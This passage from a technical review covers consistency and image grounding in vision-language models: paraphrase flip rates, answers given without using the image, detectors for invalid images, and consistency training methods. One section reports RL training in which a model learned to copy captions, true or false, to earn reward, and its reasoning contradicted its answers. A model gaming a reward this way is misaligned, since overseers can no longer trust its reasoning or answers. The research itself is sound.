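MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as MedGemma-4B, and its answers depended less on the image. The researchers see a trade-off between stability and use of the image. The evidence is weak because they tested only three models, and CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern. It flipped more often than MedGemma-4B and used the image less. MedGemma-27B was the most accurate of the three, so some of its unchanged answers probably came from a correct prior.

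A language prior doesn't always give stable answers. MedGemma-4B flipped on 44% of the questions when the image was blank, far more than when it had the X-ray.

On 200 PadChest questions for which radiologists had marked the relevant region, MedGemma-4B's strongest attention covered 14.2% of that region when its answer stayed the same and 8.4% when it flipped. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. The difference is still compatible with a model being consistent without using the image, because a model that ignores every image can give stable answers even if one that usually uses the image may become unstable when it fails to find the evidence.

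Some of MedGemma-4B's flips have been traced to a feature inside the model that responds to formal wording. The feature is active when a question asks for "radiographic evidence" of a finding, and the model is then more likely to answer "no", whereas casual wording leaves it mostly inactive and makes "yes" more likely. Switching the feature off lowered the flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. The model also kept its answer slightly less often when the image was blank (63.1%, down from 66.4%), so reducing flips doesn't necessarily make a model ignore the image more.

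### Stable answers that don't need the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, sort individual answers by whether each stays the same across all rewordings of the question and whether removing the image changes it. An answer that is stable across rewordings is "ideal" if it changes without the image and "dangerous" if it doesn't. An unstable answer is "fragile" if it changes without the image and "worst" if it doesn't. The table shows the percentage of answers in each category for two models, before any training for consistency.

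| Model and dataset | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 0.0 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 3.9 | 16.7 | 65.4 | 14.1 |
| MedGemma-4B, PadChest | 9.3 | 47.9 | 9.1 | 33.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, MIMIC-CXR | 31.6 | 13.3 | 25.5 | 29.6 |

LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate of only 1.5% on PadChest, and all of its stable answers were the same without the image. It was also right 82.6% of the time, because "yes" was correct for 81% of the questions. Across the models, "dangerous" answers on PadChest tended to be more confident than "fragile" ones, so an overseer who withheld uncertain answers would mostly withhold those that depended on the image.

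*PSF-Med* gives the same model a flip rate of 58.2% on the same dataset. The researchers don't explain the gap, but the two papers determined the model's answers differently. In *PSF-Med*, the model wrote a reply, and a program searched it for words such as "present" or "not seen" and dropped unclear replies (11.3% of LLaVA-Rad's on PadChest). *Consistent but Dangerous* compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. By that method, a model that always gives "yes" the higher probability counts as perfectly stable, even if its written replies would have varied.

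The question sets also differed. *Consistent but Dangerous* used 861 questions from PadChest, 732 of them for LLaVA-Rad, and *PSF-Med* used 14,750. The smaller set is a "flip bank", which in *PSF-Med* means questions on which MedGemma-4B had changed its answer. If the researchers selected this set in the same way, that would explain why MedGemma-4B's flip rate moved in the opposite direction, from 42.4% to 81.7%. Its flip rate on MIMIC-CXR also varies between samples, from 42.9% on the 98 questions in *Consistent but Dangerous* to 14.6% on 158 questions in Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*.

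On the PadChest sample, MedGemma-4B would have scored about 98% without the X-rays, compared with 42% with them. The no-image score can be calculated from the accuracy figures for the four categories, because when a yes/no answer changes after the image is removed, exactly one of the two answers is right. Something about the questions or their selection seems to give the answers away, so results on this sample may not carry over to ordinary X-ray questions.

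The flip rate and the "dangerous" share had a correlation of −0.89 across both datasets and five versions of the two models, including some trained for consistency. This follows partly from the definitions, because a "dangerous" answer has to be stable. A model that flips on 80% of questions can have at most 20% "dangerous" answers, however little it uses the image. If the same fraction of stable answers were image-independent in every case, the correlation would be exactly −1.

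There are two ways to remove this effect. Among stable answers only, the correlation between the flip rate and the share of answers that stayed the same without the image is about −0.57. Among all answers, it is about −0.83, but it weakens to about −0.5 without the PadChest results for the two untrained models, which are the extremes. With ten closely related data points, this is modest evidence that models whose answers flip less often also use the image less.

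### What an unchanged answer shows

An answer can stay the same without the image because the image and the model's prior agree. A model that read every X-ray perfectly but answered "yes" whenever it had no image would keep 81% of its answers on the PadChest sample, and *Consistent but Dangerous* would put all of those answers in the "dangerous" category. LLaVA-Rad kept 99%, so it was probably ignoring most of the images. On the MIMIC-CXR sample, where "yes" and "no" were about equally common, the same hypothetical model would keep about half its answers. LLaVA-Rad kept 79% and MedGemma-4B kept 55%.

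An overseer without labels doesn't know how common each correct answer is, so they can't calculate this baseline. A single unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model could have reached it without the image.

A changed answer doesn't prove grounding either. A model that said "yes" when asked whether an X-ray shows a fracture may reasonably say "no" when shown a grey rectangle instead, whether or not it used the X-ray for its first answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as ambiguous. If a model answers confidently both with and without an image but gives different answers, it may have used the image, or the image's presence may merely have triggered a different guess.

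The type of blank image can also change the result. Lan and colleagues let models answer "unknown". Gemma-3-12B never chose that answer when there was no image, but chose it 78% of the time when the image was covered in heavy noise. Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it in any condition.

An overseer who can see a model's probabilities can detect some use of the image that the basic test misses by comparing only answers. When LLaVA-Rad answered without the PadChest images, its probabilities for "yes" and "no" almost always shifted measurably, even though the more likely answer stayed the same. Lan and colleagues similarly found that a model's support for the correct answer could weaken substantially without its choice changing. However, even a large shift doesn't show that the model used the right part of the image.

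Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of mirages in the models' internal activity. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave much the same response without the image, and trained simple classifiers to predict the label. Classifiers that used only the activity with the image present were right about 60–80% of the time in most tests. Those that used the difference between the activity with and without the image reached 97%, but the label depends on how similar the two responses are, so some of this accuracy comes from how the label was defined. They suggest that a model may either answer directly from the text or form an internal picture of an image that isn't there, but they haven't yet tested this by intervening on the model.

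### Swapping in another image

Replacing the image with another real one avoids the oddness of a blank picture. But if the tester picks the replacement at random, the correct answer may stay the same. For a finding present in a share p of X-rays, two random X-rays have different correct answers with probability

2p(1 − p).

If the finding is present in half of the images, a perfect reader changes its answer 50% of the time. If it is present in a tenth of them, the reader changes its answer 18% of the time. MedGemma-27B's measured rate of 19.6% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each finding was.

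*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a stricter swap, in which the replacement image looks similar to the original but has a different correct answer, so a model that reads both correctly must change its answer. This test needs labels to choose the replacement, whereas equivariance checks need only a known edit. The same framework also includes a test that shuffles small squares of the image, which keeps the local textures but destroys the overall layout. If the answer stays the same after the shuffle, the model may be relying on texture alone.

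As with edited images, each swapped image needs its own conversation. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), researchers swapped the image partway through a model's reasoning and had the model look again. The more of its earlier reasoning they kept, the worse it did on questions about the new image, and models trained to reason at length got worse fastest. Showing both images together doesn't always help. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), models often gave the answer that general knowledge suggested for an edited image, and in several subject areas they did so even when they had the original for comparison.

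### Writing questions that need the image

Singla and colleagues kept 540 images fixed and varied the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. It based three of them on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. All 11 models they tested did worst on the fourth kind. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, answered 49.8% of the original questions correctly but 10.0% of those written from the image alone.

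This drop alone doesn't show that the model had been relying on the wording, because the new questions were also harder to answer. They were harder to write correctly too, and human reviewers changed the reference answers to 42.8% of the questions written from the image alone, compared with 12–22% for the other kinds.

The no-image test gives clearer evidence. Without images, six open models answered 1–9% of the questions correctly. Even on the original questions, their accuracy fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. These drops are much larger than those in *Mirage*, partly because multiple-choice and yes/no questions are easier to guess than open-ended ones.

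Questions like these help a developer find out whether a model can use images at all, but not whether it used the image for a particular answer. Swapping the image can test that, but only if the overseer knows whether the correct answer should change.

### Detecting images that don't support an answer

An overseer can also check whether the image is relevant before accepting any answer about it. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, do this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Their detector compares the question with small patches of the image at each stage of CLIP's processing and averages the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, the match usually gets stronger in the later stages. The final score is

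0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope,

where the gain is the late match minus the early match, and the slope measures how steadily the match rises.

They tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, an unrelated image of the same kind, an unrelated image of a different kind, or a black rectangle. Their mirage rate is the share of all inputs where the image was invalid but the model answered anyway. It can't exceed 75%, because only three of the four image types are invalid. The rate was 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4, so they answered 76% and 97% of the invalid inputs. These figures may be too high, because they count any confident reply, including one that accurately describes the unrelated image. The detector let through only 10% of the invalid inputs, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 15% of them when asked to judge the image's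 relevance first.

Consistency under rewording was almost useless for telling relevant images from unrelated ones (AUROC 0.550), and repeated sampling did little better (0.606). A model can answer just as consistently when the image is unrelated to the question.

On chest X-rays from ReXVQA, the detector was no better than chance at distinguishing the right X-ray from another one (AUROC 0.497). CLIP can recognise that a picture is a chest X-ray, but not that it belongs to a different patient. Even with the right image, the detector can't determine whether the model read it correctly.

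### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to look at the image when the question already makes the answer predictable. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

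H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H is the uncertainty about the answer, given the information available to the model, and I is the information the image adds. If the image determines every answer and "yes" and "no" are equally common, a model that ignores the image loses one bit of information per question. If 95% of the answers are "yes", it loses only 0.29 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to them.

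Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The models learned to answer when shown the correct image and to decline in the other three cases. In an earlier training stage, the component that passes image information to the language model learned to match questions with the right images.

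A judge model counted how often the trained models answered invalid inputs as if the image supported the question. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Human checks suggest the judge overestimates these rates. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

| Input | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on blank images | 73.9 | 0.4 |
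| Mirages on wrong images of a different kind | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Refusals on correct images | 2.6 | 14.8 |

In a separate experiment, training only on correct images raised the overall mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images still left the rate at 77%, so training had to include invalid images. A detector placed in front of the untrained model could block about as many mirages as training prevented, with a similar rate of wrongful refusals, but the trained model kept more correct answers (45% against 38%).

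Models learned most easily to refuse questions paired with blank images. But a hospital is more likely to attach another patient's X-ray by mistake than a blank image, and the trained model still answered about a quarter of the questions paired with an incorrect image of the expected type.

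## How are models trained to be consistent?

Training changes a model step by step to lower a loss or raise a reward. A loss is a number that is high when the model's answers are bad. In ordinary VQA training, the loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Consistency training adds a term that depends on how consistent the model's answers to related questions are.

The added term can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model correctly says that a horse in a photograph is white, but also answers "yes" when asked whether it is brown. Training can remove the contradiction by changing "yes" to "no" or "white" to "brown". Either change makes the answers consistent, but the second makes them both wrong. When Tascon-Morales and colleagues reversed one answer at random in each of LXMERT's contradictory pairs, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 69.7%. Consistency stayed at about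 76%, perhaps because an answer can belong to several pairs. To avoid replacing correct answers with wrong ones, most training methods also score the answers against correct labels.

### Turning the answer back into a question

*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, which introduced the VQA-Rephrasings dataset, also describes a way to train on rewordings that nobody has to write. It uses one model to answer questions and another to generate them:

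1. The answering model gives an answer A′ to the original question Q.
2. The generating model receives the image and A′, and writes a new question Q′.
3. The answering model gives an answer A″ to Q′.

If A is the correct answer, the loss is

L(A, A′) + λ_G L(Q, Q′) + λ_C L(A, A″),

where each L measures how far the second item is from the first, and the λs set the weights. Because the loss compares A″ with the correct answer and not with A′, the model gains nothing by making the same mistake twice.

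An answer such as "yes" fits many questions, so the generating model also learns which parts of the image the answering model used. The generating model still writes some bad questions, so the researchers kept a generated question only if the answering model got it right or it closely resembled the original. They also left out the A″ term early in training, when both models were poor and could have learned to satisfy it with nonsense.

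The human rewordings were used only for testing. Before cycle training, BUTD, which won the 2017 VQA competition, answered all four wordings correctly for 34.5% of questions. After cycle training, it did so for 42.6%. For Pythia, the share rose from 39.5% to 44.3%. Accuracy on the rewordings rose by only about 1.4 points for each model, so most of the improvement came from answering all wordings of the same questions correctly, rather than some wordings of many questions.

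### Looking at the same part of the image

Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that a model should look at the same part of an image for a question and its sub-questions. Asked whether a man had his feet on the ground, Pythia attended to his feet. Asked whether he was airborne, it attended to less relevant areas and wrongly answered no. Their method, SQuINT, uses the loss

MSE(attention for main question, attention for sub-question) + 0.1 × BCE(main answer) + 1 × BCE(sub-answer).

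MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of attention weights. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. The model has to produce the main answer using its attention for the sub-question, so it learns to reason from the same part of the image for both. Both BCE terms use correct labels, which guards against the model matching its attention but answering wrongly.

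The table shows the results on held-out questions, in per cent. The middle column is for Pythia after training on the same sub-questions without the attention term.

| | Pythia | Trained on sub-questions | Trained with SQuINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-question right when main question right | 71.7 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| The same, on a balanced set of sub-questions | 75.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Sub-question right when main question wrong | 57.6 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
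| Accuracy on the whole VQA dataset | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.7 |

SQuINT made Pythia about five points more consistent with almost no loss of accuracy, but ordinary training on the sub-questions improved consistency nearly as much. Accuracy on sub-questions also rose more where the main answer was wrong (7 points) than where it was right (5 points), so the model had become better at sub-questions in general without linking them more closely to the main question. On the balanced set, which prevents a model from gaining by favouring common answers, consistency hardly changed.

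### Generating implied questions

Goel and colleagues adapted cycle training to implied questions. Their method, IQ-VQA, has a generator that receives the question, the model's answer and the type of implied question to produce (equivalent, necessary or mutually exclusive). The generator learned from questions generated by Ribeiro and colleagues' program. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors in the original answer (weight 1), the generated question (0.5) and the answer to the implied question (1.5). Using correct labels for both answers again helps prevent the model from resolving an inconsistency by making a correct answer wrong.

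BUTD's consistency rose from 65% to 88% on held-out questions written by the program, but only from 67% to 74% on questions written by people. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning how the program phrases its questions. BUTD's ordinary accuracy stayed at 63.6%. BUTD reached 97% on necessary conditions, but a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

Training BUTD directly on the program's questions gave almost the same consistency on the human-written ones (74.2% against 74.4%), so the generator added little. It also made mistakes, such as producing "Are 3 devices in the picture?" as a supposedly equivalent question for a picture with five devices. Equivalent questions are labeled "yes", so training on this one would teach the model a wrong answer. A filter removed generated questions that differed too much from the program's versions, but a question with only the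 number wrong might pass.

### A loss for broken implications

Instead of generating questions, Tascon-Morales and colleagues penalise a model for accepting a statement while rejecting another that follows from it. Let π₁ be the probability the model gives to a sufficient condition, such as "the horse is white", and π₂ the probability it gives to the necessary condition, "the horse is not brown". The implication loss is

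L_cons = −(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂.

If the model is 90% sure that the horse is white (π₁) but only 10% sure that it is not brown (π₂), the loss is 4.14 (using natural logarithms). Raising π₂ to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.33. Lowering π₁ to 0.1 gives the same reduction, although the model then rejects both true statements, so the implication loss alone doesn't favor the correct repair.

The researchers therefore add it, with a weight λ, to the ordinary loss, which uses the correct answers. In this example, the right repair lowers the ordinary loss from 2.41 to 0.21, and the wrong repair raises it to 4.61. The right repair always gives the lowest total. But if λ is above about 0.58, even the wrong repair gives a lower total than leaving the contradiction in place, so training may produce it. This fits the experiments, in which consistency kept rising as λ increased, while accuracy rose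 at first and then slowly fell.

With a suitable λ, LXMERT's consistency on held-out questions rose from 76.2% to 78.8%, and its accuracy hardly changed (75.1% to 75.2%). The gains were larger for questions about retinal photographs, where the relations between questions were known rather than predicted by a language model. There, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.6% and consistency from 90.0% to 95.8%.

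The researchers also report that training LXMERT fixed 4,553 of 5,771 inconsistencies and introduced 1,562 new ones. By these counts, the total fell by about half, but by the percentages it fell by only about a tenth. The counts may come from a model trained with a larger λ.

### Rewarding both accuracy and agreement

ConVLM, which Jing and colleagues published alongside ConVBench in 2026, uses reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of related questions, with answers, for 5,000 photographs. The model being trained answers each question eight times, and training makes the answers that earn above-average rewards more likely. An answer earns 1 point if it matches GPT-4.1's. It also earns 0.5 points if both it and the answer to the paired question match GPT-4.1's, or if neither does.

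| This answer | Paired answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

As long as the reward for agreement is smaller than the reward for accuracy, a right answer earns more than a wrong one, whatever the paired answer is. The model therefore can't increase its reward by making a right answer wrong.

An answer counts as right here if it matches GPT-4.1's, but GPT-4.1 often got both questions in a pair wrong. The accuracy reward then goes to wrong answers. If each question has only two possible answers, though, getting both wrong doesn't change the agreement reward. Suppose GPT-4.1 answers that a batter has hit the ball and that the ball is flying away. The agreement reward then goes to "hit" with "away" and to "not hit" with "towards". It would go to the same two combinations if GPT-4.1 had given the opposite answer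 to both questions.

Jing and colleagues tried several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table shows the results, in per cent, on ConVBench pairs and on V*, the set of questions about high-resolution images.

| Training | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong | V* accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 8.7 | 58.1 | 64.4 |
| Accuracy and agreement rewards (ConVLM) | 64.4 | 4.9 | 30.7 | 80.2 |
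| The same, with agreement worth 0.3 | 60.3 | 7.2 | 32.6 | 76.3 |
| Agreement reward only | 61.7 | 5.4 | 32.9 | 75.5 |
| Imitating GPT-4.1's answers | 67.0 | 5.5 | 27.5 | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on other data | 41.7 | 8.2 | 50.1 | 75.4 |

ConVLM became more consistent mainly by getting both answers right more often, and pairs with two wrong answers became rarer. This also happened with the agreement reward alone, even though that reward scores two wrong answers as highly as two right ones. A likely reason is that the untrained model already answered about 62% of the individual questions correctly, so a right answer was usually paired with another right one. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, the same reward would tend to reinforce the error.

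V* is the better test of whether the training generalises, because most of the ConVBench images come from the same photo collection as the training images, and its questions follow the same instructions. Training the model to imitate GPT-4.1's answers gave better results on ConVBench than ConVLM did, but lowered accuracy on V* below that of the untrained model. ConVLM raised V* accuracy by 16 points, but reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples from another dataset raised it by 11, so most of ConVLM's gain may have little to do with paired questions.

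The experiments don't show how much the agreement reward adds. The run labeled "without consistency" only lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.3, and no run uses the accuracy reward alone on the paired questions. Some of the ConVBench gain may also come from learning to reply in the expected form. The untrained model got exactly one question right in 58% of pairs, compared with the 47% expected if its mistakes were independent, so it may have had trouble with one of the two question formats.

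### Adapting the model to one input

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, change the model while it is in use, separately for each question. Their method needs several variants of an input that should have the same answer, but no correct answers. For K variants, it minimises

0.5 × L_CE + L_PL.

The agreement loss, L_CE, compares the model's word probabilities for every pair of variants. It falls as the probabilities become more alike and as the model becomes more certain. The pseudo-label loss, L_PL, groups similar answers, takes the most common answer in the largest group and trains the model to give it for every variant. If three variants give "white" and one gives "silver", training pushes the model towards answering "white" for all four.

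The method makes up to four small updates to the model and keeps the version whose answers agree most. This avoids updating too far, which lowered scores in tests, but it also selects for the same consistency that the researchers then measure.

The method has no safeguard against wrong repairs beyond the chance that the majority is right. If three variants give "silver" for a white van, the method changes the one correct answer to "silver" as well. The table compares the method with fine-tuning on correct answers, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-R3, the researchers' earlier benchmark. Each cell gives consistency and then accuracy, in per cent.

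| Task | Unchanged | Adapted to each input | Fine-tuned on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 49 / 36 | 79 / 40 | 64 / 43 |
| Restyled images | 19 / 10 | 34 / 18 | 51 / 25 |
| Hidden objects | 66 / 16 | 72 / 31 | 75 / 64 |

The 19% for restyled images is far below the 50% in the MM-R3 study, so the set-ups probably differ. Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on all three tasks. The difference was clearest on hidden objects, where fine-tuning was twice as accurate even though the two methods were similarly consistent.

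On reworded questions, Qwen2-VL-7B's consistency rose from 66% to 94% and its accuracy rose from 67% to 72%. On restyled images, its consistency rose from 62% to 99%, but its accuracy rose only from 21% to 23%. The accuracy measure is strict about wording, so true accuracy may be higher.

Chou and colleagues also tested whether adapting to rewordings made answers to the original questions less accurate. On OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 58.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 55.1% to 54.0%. They acknowledge that adapting to one input may not correct systematic biases. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an overseer couldn't use it on most commercial models.

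### When training rewards only correct answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can make that answer less consistent with the reasoning. In one example from *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a model reasons that a room has one curtain but then chooses the correct answer, two.

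The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, and added 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. An answer in the required format earned 1 point if correct and 0.1 if wrong. A language model then judged whether the answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning. During training, accuracy generally rose, but the match between reasoning and answer tended to get worse. Results varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random starting point, sometimes more than between runs with different training data.

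The researchers call this match "faithfulness", but it shows only that the reasoning and the answer agree, not that the reasoning produced the answer. An answer that contradicts its reasoning can still be correct. When the researchers started models off with misleading reasoning, many of the correct answers contradicted the preceding reasoning. Commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched their answers to their reasoning much more reliably than the open models.

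Giving credit only to answers that were both correct and consistent with the model's reasoning kept answers and reasoning in agreement. It also discourages the model from fixing a mismatch by changing a correct answer to fit faulty reasoning, because the wrong answer would earn no credit.

This reward worked badly when the researchers also tried to teach the model to resist misleading text. They added a correct or incorrect caption, or the beginning of a line of reasoning, to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. When the model copied a correct caption, it gave the right answer with matching reasoning and earned the full reward, so it learned to copy captions whether or not they were true. One picture showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that called the carrots celery. The model repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks".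 A model trained on the same kinds of added text, but rewarded only for correct answers, described the picture for itself and answered "carrot sticks".

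## Does consistency still signal correctness after a model is trained on it?

Most of the training methods described so far use correct labels to stop a model from becoming consistently wrong. Consensus training uses no labels. The model answers several variants of a question, and training makes its most common answer more likely. Chou and colleagues apply a method of this kind to one input at a time. An overseer with no answer key could train a model this way on any collection of images. But after such training, a model's answers may agree only because training rewarded agreement, which is a problem if the overseer also uses agreement to decide which answers to accept.

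### How a wrong answer hardens

Suppose a photograph shows a white van. Across many variants of the question, a model calls it "silver" 40% of the time, "white" 30%, "grey" 20% and "blue" 10%. Suppose also that each training update doubles the odds of the most common answer. The table shows how these percentages change. The last column is L, the measure from the chart study of how widely the wrong answers are spread.

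| Updates | "Silver" | "White" (correct) | "Grey" or "blue" | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 57 | 21 | 21 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 73 | 14 | 14 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 84 | 8 | 8 | 1.09 |

Agreement has more than doubled, but the model is less accurate. Its wrong answers are also less spread out, so the level of agreement that would guarantee a correct answer (1/L) has risen from 57% to 91%.

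Suppose the model answers a second question correctly 70% of the time, and the same three updates raise this to 95%. Its average accuracy on the two questions barely changes, from 50% to 51%, and the correct answer to the second question still has higher agreement than "silver" has on the first. But an overseer who asks eight variants of each question and accepts only unanimous answers can now rely on those answers much less. If the eight answers are independent, the chance of a unanimous correct answer to the second question rises from 6% to 66%, and the chance of a unanimous "silver" on the first rises from less than 0.1% to 25%. The unanimous correct answer was 88 times as likely as the unanimous "silver" before training, and is less than three times as likely afterwards.

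### Training on redrawn charts

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own answers. The model answered each question about eight redrawings of a chart, and its most common answer became the label. Training took three passes over 250 questions about bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts. They then tested the model on those types and on two it had not trained on, pie charts and charts with a logarithmic axis.

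They ran the experiment five times, three times on one set of charts with different random seeds and once on each of two other sets. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and in the AUROC of the agreement score. "Aggregated" means the most common answer across the eight redrawings, or the median for numerical answers.

| Run | Trained types: one drawing | Trained types: aggregated | Held-out types: one drawing | Held-out types: aggregated | AUROC, trained types | AUROC, held-out types |
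|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 | −0.014 | +0.100 |
| 2 | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 | −0.124 | +0.080 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 | −0.083 | +0.033 |
| 4 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 | −0.052 | +0.009 |
| 5 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 | −0.122 | +0.069 |

In every run, agreement on the held-out types rose and accuracy fell, and accuracy fell further for answers aggregated over eight drawings than for answers from one drawing. Before training, aggregation raised accuracy by about six points, because correct answers on some drawings could offset errors on others. After training, the answers vary less between drawings, so the overseer learns little more from eight drawings than from one.

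The AUROC results are harder to interpret. On the trained types, agreement became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, as one would expect if training had made the model give some wrong answers more consistently. On the held-out types, it became better, perhaps because the answers that were still correct were mostly the easy ones. The paper describes this as the model growing more confident on charts that it now answers worse, but AUROC measures how well agreement ranks the answers, not how confident the model is. An overseer could therefore still use agreement to decide which answers on the held-out types to check first, but couldn't assume that a given agreement score meant the same error rate as before.

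Hardening alone can't explain the fall in accuracy. It leaves the most common answer unchanged, as in the van example, so aggregated accuracy would stay the same. Here it fell by at least 10 points on the held-out types, so training must have changed many of the most common answers from right to wrong. Scatter charts may have contributed. They made up a fifth of the training questions, and the untrained model answered only 20–32% of them correctly, so many of their labels must have been wrong. Accuracy on scatter charts stayed about the same in three runs and fell to between 0% and 6% in the other two. But repeated training on 250 questions from a few chart types could damage a model even if every label were correct. The experiment had no comparison run on correct labels, so it can't separate this effect from that of wrong labels.

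### Gains on nine benchmarks

An earlier study seems to have found the opposite. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) trained SmolVLM2-2.2B on its own consensus and raised its average score on nine benchmarks from 43.8 to 50.3.

The method makes 16 altered copies of each input, for example by blurring or rotating the image and adding typing errors to the question. The model then writes a single answer one word at a time, averaging each possible next word's probability across the copies and choosing the word with the highest average. The result can differ from a vote among the copies. Suppose "silver" has a probability of 0.6 and "white" 0.4 on three copies, while "white" has 0.98 on a fourth. "Silver" would win a vote, but "white" has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.45.

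The method can stop there, or it can train the model on the averaged answer and repeat the process. In the second version, it restores the original weights before the next question. The table shows both versions.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Averaging only | Averaging and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.2 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
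| AI2D (science diagrams) | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| MME-RealWorld (multiple choice) | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| AMBER (yes/no questions) | 68.7 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| OCRVQA (book covers) | 0.0 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| COCO (captions) | 9.1 | 16.9 | 35.9 |

The trained model's score fell on three benchmarks, and 93% of its total gain came from the last three rows. In two of those rows, the score before training was exactly zero. A model that scores 73 on questions about text in photographs is unlikely to get every GQA question wrong, since many need only a yes or no. It more likely answered in a form that the scoring program rejected.

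Another experiment by the researchers supports this explanation. They normally add the original question after each altered one. When they left it out and the model received only the garbled version, its GQA score rose from 5.5 to 31.2, although its scores on seven of the other eight benchmarks fell. Garbled questions can't have improved the model's vision, but they could have changed how it phrased its replies. Format could also matter for COCO, which scores captions by how many words they share with captions written by people.

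On the other six benchmarks, the untrained model scored 64.2 on average. Averaging alone raised this to 66.6, but training on the result removed most of that gain, leaving 64.9. Kaya and colleagues suggest that strong updates can disrupt abilities a model already has.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. The difference between charts and photographs doesn't fully explain the results, because the trained model gained 2.5 points on ChartQA. The most important difference is probably how long the changes from training lasted. Kaya and colleagues discard the changes after each question, so a wrong consensus can harm only the answer to that question. In the chart experiment, the changes remained and affected the model's answers about other charts. The studies also used different models, alterations and ways of forming the label, and neither varied these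 one at a time.

### When a wrong majority persists

Discarding the changes after each question limits the damage, but it may also prevent the model from correcting a wrong majority. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, prove this for reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Let p₀(a) be the initial probability of answer a, and let r(a) be 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the others. A penalty, with strength β, discourages the model from moving away from p₀. The best possible update is then

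p_new(a) ∝ p₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β).

Training raises the probability of only the most common answer, which starts with the highest probability. If "silver" is the most common answer at the start, it remains so after any number of updates. The majority answer is therefore exactly as accurate after training as before.

The penalty limits hardening. Each update starts again from p₀, so repeating the update has no further effect. If the first update raises "silver" from 40% to 57%, later updates leave it at 57%. In the earlier table, which assumes no penalty, "silver" keeps rising.

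In practice, the model estimates its most common answer from a limited sample, which may be misleading. The paper also guarantees that if the leading answer starts with a probability of at least 75% and the model samples 32 answers per round, that answer has at least a 98% chance of staying the most common for ten rounds. For narrow leads, the bounds can be useless. With "silver" at 40% and "white" at 30%, a sample of 32 answers would contain more "white" than "silver" about a fifth of the time, and the update would then favour "white", the correct answer. Sampling error could also cause training to replace a correct majority with a wrong one.

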